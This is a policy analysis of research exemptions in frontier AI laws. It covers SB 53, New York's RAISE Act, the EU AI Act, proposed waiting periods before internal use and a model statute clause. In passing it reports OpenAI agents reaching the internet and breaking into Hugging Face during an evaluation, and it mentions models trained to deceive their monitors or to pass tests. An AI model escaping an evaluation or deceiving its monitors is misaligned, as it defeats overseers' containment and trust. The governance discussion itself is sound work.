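| California's SB 53 | Start of a training run above 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports on models never deployed | The developer, which also interprets "extensively" | Incident reports, and for large developers a framework and risk summaries |
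| New York and Illinois | Much as in California, with a link to the state | Much as in California | The developer | Much as in California, plus a yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Shortly before release, if the developer agrees | Models that stay in-house, and open-weight models | The developer and the NSA | General law |
| China's Interim Measures | A service to the mainland public | Research, development and use without such a service | The developer | Ethics review, cybersecurity law and data law |
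| China's AI ethics measures | Research with ethical risks | No research exemption | The organisation's own committee | Outside experts also review listed work |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | Nothing to exempt | Nobody | General law and voluntary tests |

A regulator or court can overrule the developer later, but only after learning that the model exists.

### Three gaps and their remedies

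Kwon and Casper compared the EU AI Act, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as they stood in January 2026 and found the same three gaps in each.

A law's scope can be unclear if its research exemption has vague limits, its definition of deployment omits internal use, or it lets companies set their own thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice, for instance, lets signatories define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable, so a company could describe its internal environment as low-risk and use weaker safeguards there. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does instead of what its developer calls it. Duties could begin when the company relies on the system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. They admit that regulators would depend on companies to report these facts. A limit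 on the total computation spent running a model would be easier to verify, but it might be a poor measure of the danger.

Another gap is that laws rely on checks at fixed moments, while internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day in February and connects to new tools. By March its abilities may be very different, even though the company has judged each change too small to report. One assessed system can also split into several variants that develop separately. Kwon and Casper propose a new assessment when a model shows certain abilities, takes on certain tasks or is involved in repeated incidents. Alternatively, companies could log changes continuously and give inspectors regular access. The drawbacks are more paperwork, a risk that companies will train models to pass the tests, and a need for inspectors who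 can interpret what they see.

Finally, regulators can't ask about systems they don't know exist. To show that a law covers a model, they need to know how much computation went into it and what it does, but they often can't demand this information until they have shown that the law applies. New York's register identifies developers but not their internal models. Kwon and Casper would add the underlying test data and methods to California's confidential summaries. Regulators would then need secure storage and expert staff, which Kwon and Casper call a substantial requirement but one that banking, nuclear and medicines regulators already meet.

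Kwon and Casper also list possible penalties: fines scaled to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misdescribe internal systems, and a ban on releasing products until the company complies internally. These penalties deter no one if breaches go unnoticed, so they consider whistleblower protection essential.

They describe these options without recommending one. The information gap seems the most urgent problem, because a regulator can't apply a better definition or a better-timed check to a model it doesn't know about.

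### Good and bad wording

Much of the first gap, and some of the others, comes down to the words of the exemption.

| Choice | Weak wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "models developed primarily for research" | "models used solely for research, until someone uses them for anything else" |
| Who benefits | "accredited universities" | "research, whoever carries it out" |
| Threshold | "models that pose a serious risk" | "models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or with an ability listed in the schedule" |
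| End of research | "when the developer uses the model extensively" | "when anyone relies on the model for work other than testing it" |
| Transfer | "when the university transfers full intellectual property rights" | "when anyone receives the weights for use outside research" |
| Surviving duties | "this Act does not apply to research" | "research remains subject to the duties on security, incidents and whistleblowers" |

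### "Sole purpose" and "primary purpose"

If an exemption covers models used "primarily" for research, a company could justify claiming it by counting hours of use. Researchers may be the heaviest users of an internal model at a frontier company, so the company could call it a research model even while the model writes code for products. Requiring that a model be used "solely" for research prevents this, but it can also deny the exemption to people who did nothing wrong. Wernick and Meding point out that researchers often can't foresee when their work will cross from science into product development, especially in partnerships with companies. A university could lose its exemption because of something its partner did.

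The words "until someone uses them for anything else" soften the effect because duties begin only on the day the use changes. The earlier research stays lawful, and nobody has to predict how it will later be used. The law could also place the new duties on whoever changed the use, which would protect a university whose partner didn't disclose that its sales staff had started using the model.

Uncertainty may deter researchers as much as the duties themselves. A graduate student without a lawyer may not publish. Wernick and Meding want the EU to revise the AI Act or issue an authoritative interpretation, so that researchers can learn their duties without one of them first being taken to court. Until then, they advise researchers to publish models instead of complete systems, state that each model is solely for scientific research, and require downloaders to accept that any other use may trigger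 a provider's duties. They concede that this works poorly for general-purpose models and that companies shouldn't rely on it for products.

Most academics would find a computation threshold more reassuring than any definition of science. A student can check whether a model is far below the threshold, but can't be sure whether a court would count a project as science if a car manufacturer partly funds it.

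### Exempting a body or an activity

An exemption for accredited universities is easy to apply, but it would cover a university that trained a frontier model for a commercial sponsor and leave out a non-profit safety group doing the same experiments as a university. New York's 2025 text excluded sponsored commercial work from its exemption but did not exempt such non-profits.

Exempting research as an activity treats universities and companies alike, so companies can claim the exemption for real science. Some commentators cited by Wernick and Meding already accept this for units such as Google Health in certain circumstances. Some companies will claim the exemption opportunistically, so it needs stricter limits on dangerous models than an exemption for universities might.

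Universities can handle less compliance work than large companies. Wernick and Meding argue that public research institutions should get the same support under the AI Act as small businesses. Giving universities this support seems better than fully exempting them, because help with forms doesn't weaken the protection of dangerous model weights.

### Computation and capability

A developer can calculate the computation for a training run before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the company's chips and electricity bills. But a threshold of 10^26 FLOP doesn't cover a smaller model that is very good at hacking, and it could cover an enormous model that only forecasts the weather. A capability test measures the dangerous abilities themselves, but usually only after training, and a company can delay the test or train the model to do badly on it.

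A law can require notice from developers who use more than a set amount of computation, and also from those below that threshold whose models have dangerous capabilities. The capability rule should cover what the developer "knows or should know" about, because otherwise a company could avoid its duties by not testing. "Should know" may worry a small laboratory, though. For a model built on someone else's weights, the law could limit the phrase to capabilities that published tests have already shown.

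*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a relative test. The rules would cover a family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to go through the required checks, and also above an absolute minimum. This would keep up with progress without a new statute. It would also address the problem of gradual change that Kwon and Casper describe, because small improvements since the last checked model would add up. Someone would still have to define "substantially", preferably by naming the tests and the size of the difference.

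Many governments lack the experts to run such tests. Checking computation records takes much less expertise, which is a good reason to base the first notice on them and have approved auditors measure abilities. Even then, officials must decide which reports deserve attention. Ziosi and colleagues describe how incident information is sorted as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

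### When research becomes operational use

A test often involves real work. Engineers might give a new model a hundred bugs from the company's own software to see how many it can fix. If they then put the fixes into the product instead of discarding them, they have used the model as well as tested it.

A workable test of when research ends is therefore whether anyone keeps the model's output for a purpose other than evaluating the model. Unlike "extensively", this test doesn't depend on the number of users, so it covers five researchers who direct thousands of agents. An auditor can also check it, since companies normally record who wrote each change to their code.

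The rule needs an exception for dangers that turn up during a test. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and the law shouldn't punish a company for warning people about such a discovery or repairing its own systems. The exception should cover only those two responses, or companies will describe ordinary programming as repair.

A model's permissions could serve as a second sign of operational use. A model that can change production systems or start training runs is being used for more than testing, even if its developer still calls the work an experiment. But some safety tests deliberately give a model broad permissions to see whether it abuses them. A law could therefore treat such permissions as evidence of operational use that the developer can rebut by showing the test plan.

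### From a university to a company, or to everyone

New York's 2025 text didn't clearly cover a university that licensed a model to a company instead of selling it. If the law attaches the duties to the weights, anyone who receives a copy for use outside research becomes responsible for that use, regardless of who owns the model under the contract. The university should also have to pass on what it knows about the model's dangerous abilities, since the company might not repeat the tests.

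Publication is more difficult because anyone could receive the work. Wernick and Meding suggest labelling academic releases as "pre-compliant research publications", with safeguards to keep companies from using the label to avoid their duties. A label is enough for a small model that sorts galaxies, but it won't restrain a criminal who downloads a model with advanced hacking ability. Publishing the weights of such a model should therefore end the exemption.

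In the United States, requiring approval before publication may conflict with the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should still include First Amendment protections. In Junger v. Daley (2000), an appeals court held that computer source code is protected expression. But programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote.

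In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court set out protections for films subject to censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a court. A law could likewise require an AI regulator to either allow publication within a fixed period or go to court to prove the danger. This would take the regulator time and money, but it would also discourage refusals based on vague fears.

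Rules on internal use are easier to defend, because running a model on a company's own servers publishes nothing. Reporting duties raise a separate problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report on how they moderated content such as hate speech. A duty to report confidentially that someone stole a model's weights would probably be safer in court, because such a report is more factual and less political.

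### Duties that no exemption removes

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that merely storing a powerful model could pose an unacceptable threat because it could be stolen. A security duty should therefore apply to anyone who holds such a model for any purpose, even if nobody is using it.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes measures the duty could include. Frontier developers would secure their whole development environment against outsiders and their own staff, and test the defences regularly. They would publish a general description of their security programme and give a designated agency the details on request. They would also have a channel for reporting distillation attacks, in which someone uses the outputs of a developer's model to train a rival one. These measures are sensible, but providing details only on request has the weakness that Kwon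 and Casper found in other laws, because the agency first has to know what to ask about. Developers could give it that information by notifying it before training.

Incident rules should cover near misses, such as OpenAI's agents getting onto the internet in May 2026. But Kwon and Casper observe that incident reports record only failures, so they don't show regulators what normal operations look like for comparison.

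That information may have to come from staff. To report a danger, an employee must recognise it, realise that the law covers it and risk their career. SB 53's own protection covers only risk staff, and Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's law. But a contractor, an outside tester or an engineer who happens to read an agent's logs is just as likely to notice something wrong. The protection should cover all of them, and a list of reportable events in the statute would save them from having to interpret it.

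Companies reasonably worry that secrets they report to a government will leak, since a state agency's files are a tempting target and public records laws may expose them. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticizes secrecy but acknowledges that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. It asks companies to disclose how they decide whether to scale up and how they reduce risks, not everything about their models. An agency could also limit what might leak by keeping only the model's registration, the developer's contact details and the incident reports, and reading the rest on the company's premises.

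### Waiting periods and other recent proposals

In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argued that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Under this argument, no exemption should apply just because a model has no customers.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a model's release without also holding back development and internal use. If a company delays only the release, its staff can use the model to build a stronger one while outsiders can't examine it.

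The fixed wait that annawang proposed in November addresses this directly. It would work as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves a version of the model and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights.
2. For a set number of days, staff may use that version only for safety testing. A legislature would start with 10 days and might raise the period to 90.
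3. After the wait, staff may use that version for other work.

The period might grow because newer models have problems that short tests can miss, such as those that appear in large groups of agents, in long tasks or when a model has a memory. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was outside the rules would face a penalty, which the proposal does not specify. In an emergency, the auditor could permit the early release of one named version to deal with a specific incident, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and a newly corrected one could counter it. A public body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

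Training could continue throughout the delay, because further training of a version's own weights wouldn't count as use. Annawang considered blocking that too but decided against it. A block would give developers a reason to save fewer versions for testing, and better training methods would build up during the delay and could then produce a sudden jump.

The hash addresses the worry about secrets because it reveals practically nothing about the model. If the developer later shows the auditor a set of weights, the auditor can tell whether it is the registered version. The hash doesn't prove which version staff are running, so the auditor also needs access to the company's logs. A waiting period also can't make the tests safe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and this proposal would have allowed that evaluation from the first day.

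Anthropic adopted a different waiting period on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at improving future models (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Its staff could apparently still use the model then for other work, such as repairing the company's software, which annawang's rule would forbid. Anthropic's version interrupts less work, but it depends on what the research is "aimed" at, which can be unclear. For example, a better way to manage large groups of agents could speed up customer service and AI research equally.

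Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors. The usual argument for making every company wait by law is that one that waits alone loses time to its rivals.

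*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole. According to Constantin, companies would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or deploy it internally, so the duty wouldn't depend on a release. The embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's, may do the most to narrow the information gap, because they might come across a model that the company's summaries leave out.

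A short wait before each new model is put to use would slow AI development only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37, because researchers kept working with the best model already in use, which was only slightly behind. These figures depend on one forecasting model, whose predictions nobody can check yet. The reasoning behind them is persuasive, but it is an argument only against using the wait to slow progress. A 60-day wait would still give testers that time with each new model before it was put to use.

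The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes stronger measures. Its first option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. Another of its ideas, which annawang quotes, would allow only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research. That would slow research far more than a 10-day wait, and it would keep the newest models out of safety research unless the law made an exception.

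In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton proposes a simpler rule that would let companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. Using a chart from METR's report on Anthropic, Brinton calculates that from late February to late September 2026 the company's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about five points on the chart's index of capabilities. Anyone can see whether a model is public, so the rule avoids most arguments about definitions. But it rewards a company for releasing a model early. It also fails to distinguish a model that might deceive its users, which is a risk wherever it is used, from one that is dangerous mainly because criminals would misuse it, which may be fairly safe with a few trusted researchers.

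### A model clause

Suppose a statute requires developers of certain models to publish a safety framework, assess risks and undergo audits. Its research exemption could read:

> 1. This Act applies to a "covered model", which is any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or any model whose holder knows or should know that it has a dangerous ability listed in the schedule.
> 2. Work whose only purpose is to study or test a covered model is exempt, whoever does it.
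> 3. The exemption ends when anyone relies on the model for other work, including work on another model, transfers its weights for such work, or publishes them.
> 4. The exemption never removes the duties to:
>    - notify the regulator before a training run above 10^26 FLOP;
>    - contain the model and protect its weights;
>    - report theft, escape or loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt;
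>    - protect staff, contractors and testers who report a danger.
> 5. Nobody may rely on a new version of a covered model for other work until ten days after registering it with an approved auditor.

Applied to five activities, the clause gives these results:

| Activity | Is it exempt? | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| A university studies how a small model computes its answers | The Act doesn't apply | Nothing, unless the model has a listed ability |
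| A safety team trains a deliberately flawed model | The Act doesn't apply to a small model, and a flawed version of a frontier model is exempt | For the frontier version, containment, incident reports and protection for people who report dangers |
| A company tests an unreleased frontier model's hacking ability | Yes | The same duties as for a flawed frontier model |
| Staff use that model to build its successor | No | Every duty in the Act, and a ten-day wait before the work starts |
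| A company trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and plans no release | Only if its sole aim is to study the result | Notice before training and the other duties in paragraph 4, plus the rest of the Act if the company has any other aim |

The university study is the easiest case, but the small published model it uses may have a listed ability that the university doesn't know about. The "should know" wording would probably excuse the university until a credible test showed that ability. After that, the university would have to secure its copy of the model.

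"Loss of control" is ambiguous when a model is deliberately trained to be flawed. A team that trains a model to deceive its monitors expects it to succeed sometimes, and if the team had to report every success, the regulator would receive too many reports of expected results. The clause would work better if it covered only events outside the conditions the team had planned. But a company shouldn't be able to avoid reporting by writing a plan that allows its agents to do anything, so the plan has to state the limits of the test before it starts.

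It is unclear whether the hacking evaluation stays exempt if the model finds a flaw in the company's own systems. Fixing the flaw means relying on the model's output, which would end the exemption under paragraph 3. The exception for warnings and repairs would solve this but make the clause longer.

Using the model to build its successor falls outside the exemption, even if the staff have good intentions. If they want the model to design safety tests for the successor, that is "work on another model", so they must wait ten days and meet the Act's other duties. Legislators who find this too strict could exempt safety research, but the limits of that exemption would be hard to enforce. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful to customers, and companies would have a strong incentive to call it safety work.

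The answer is least certain for the training run, because it depends on what the company means to do with a model that doesn't exist yet. The company could say it only wants to study the model, avoid the framework and the audits for months, and then change its mind. Paragraph 4 limits the damage, since the regulator would know about the run and the company would have to protect the weights from the start. Paragraph 5 would also require the company to register the model before putting it to use. A stricter version would deny the exemption to every run above the threshold. Very few purely scientific projects are that large, so this would probably hinder little research today, though it might hinder more as computation gets cheaper.

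The company could also train the model in another country. Moving is expensive for a developer whose staff and data centres are in one place, but much easier for one that rents computing power. A government has more influence if the company wants to sell something in its market. It could keep the company's products off that market until the company's internal models met the rules everywhere, a penalty Kwon and Casper list. Other countries may resent this, and it has no effect on a developer with nothing to sell.

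A national minimum would give companies less reason to move between US states. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. A company could still choose the state with the fewest additional rules, but it couldn't escape the security and reporting duties by moving from San Francisco to Texas.
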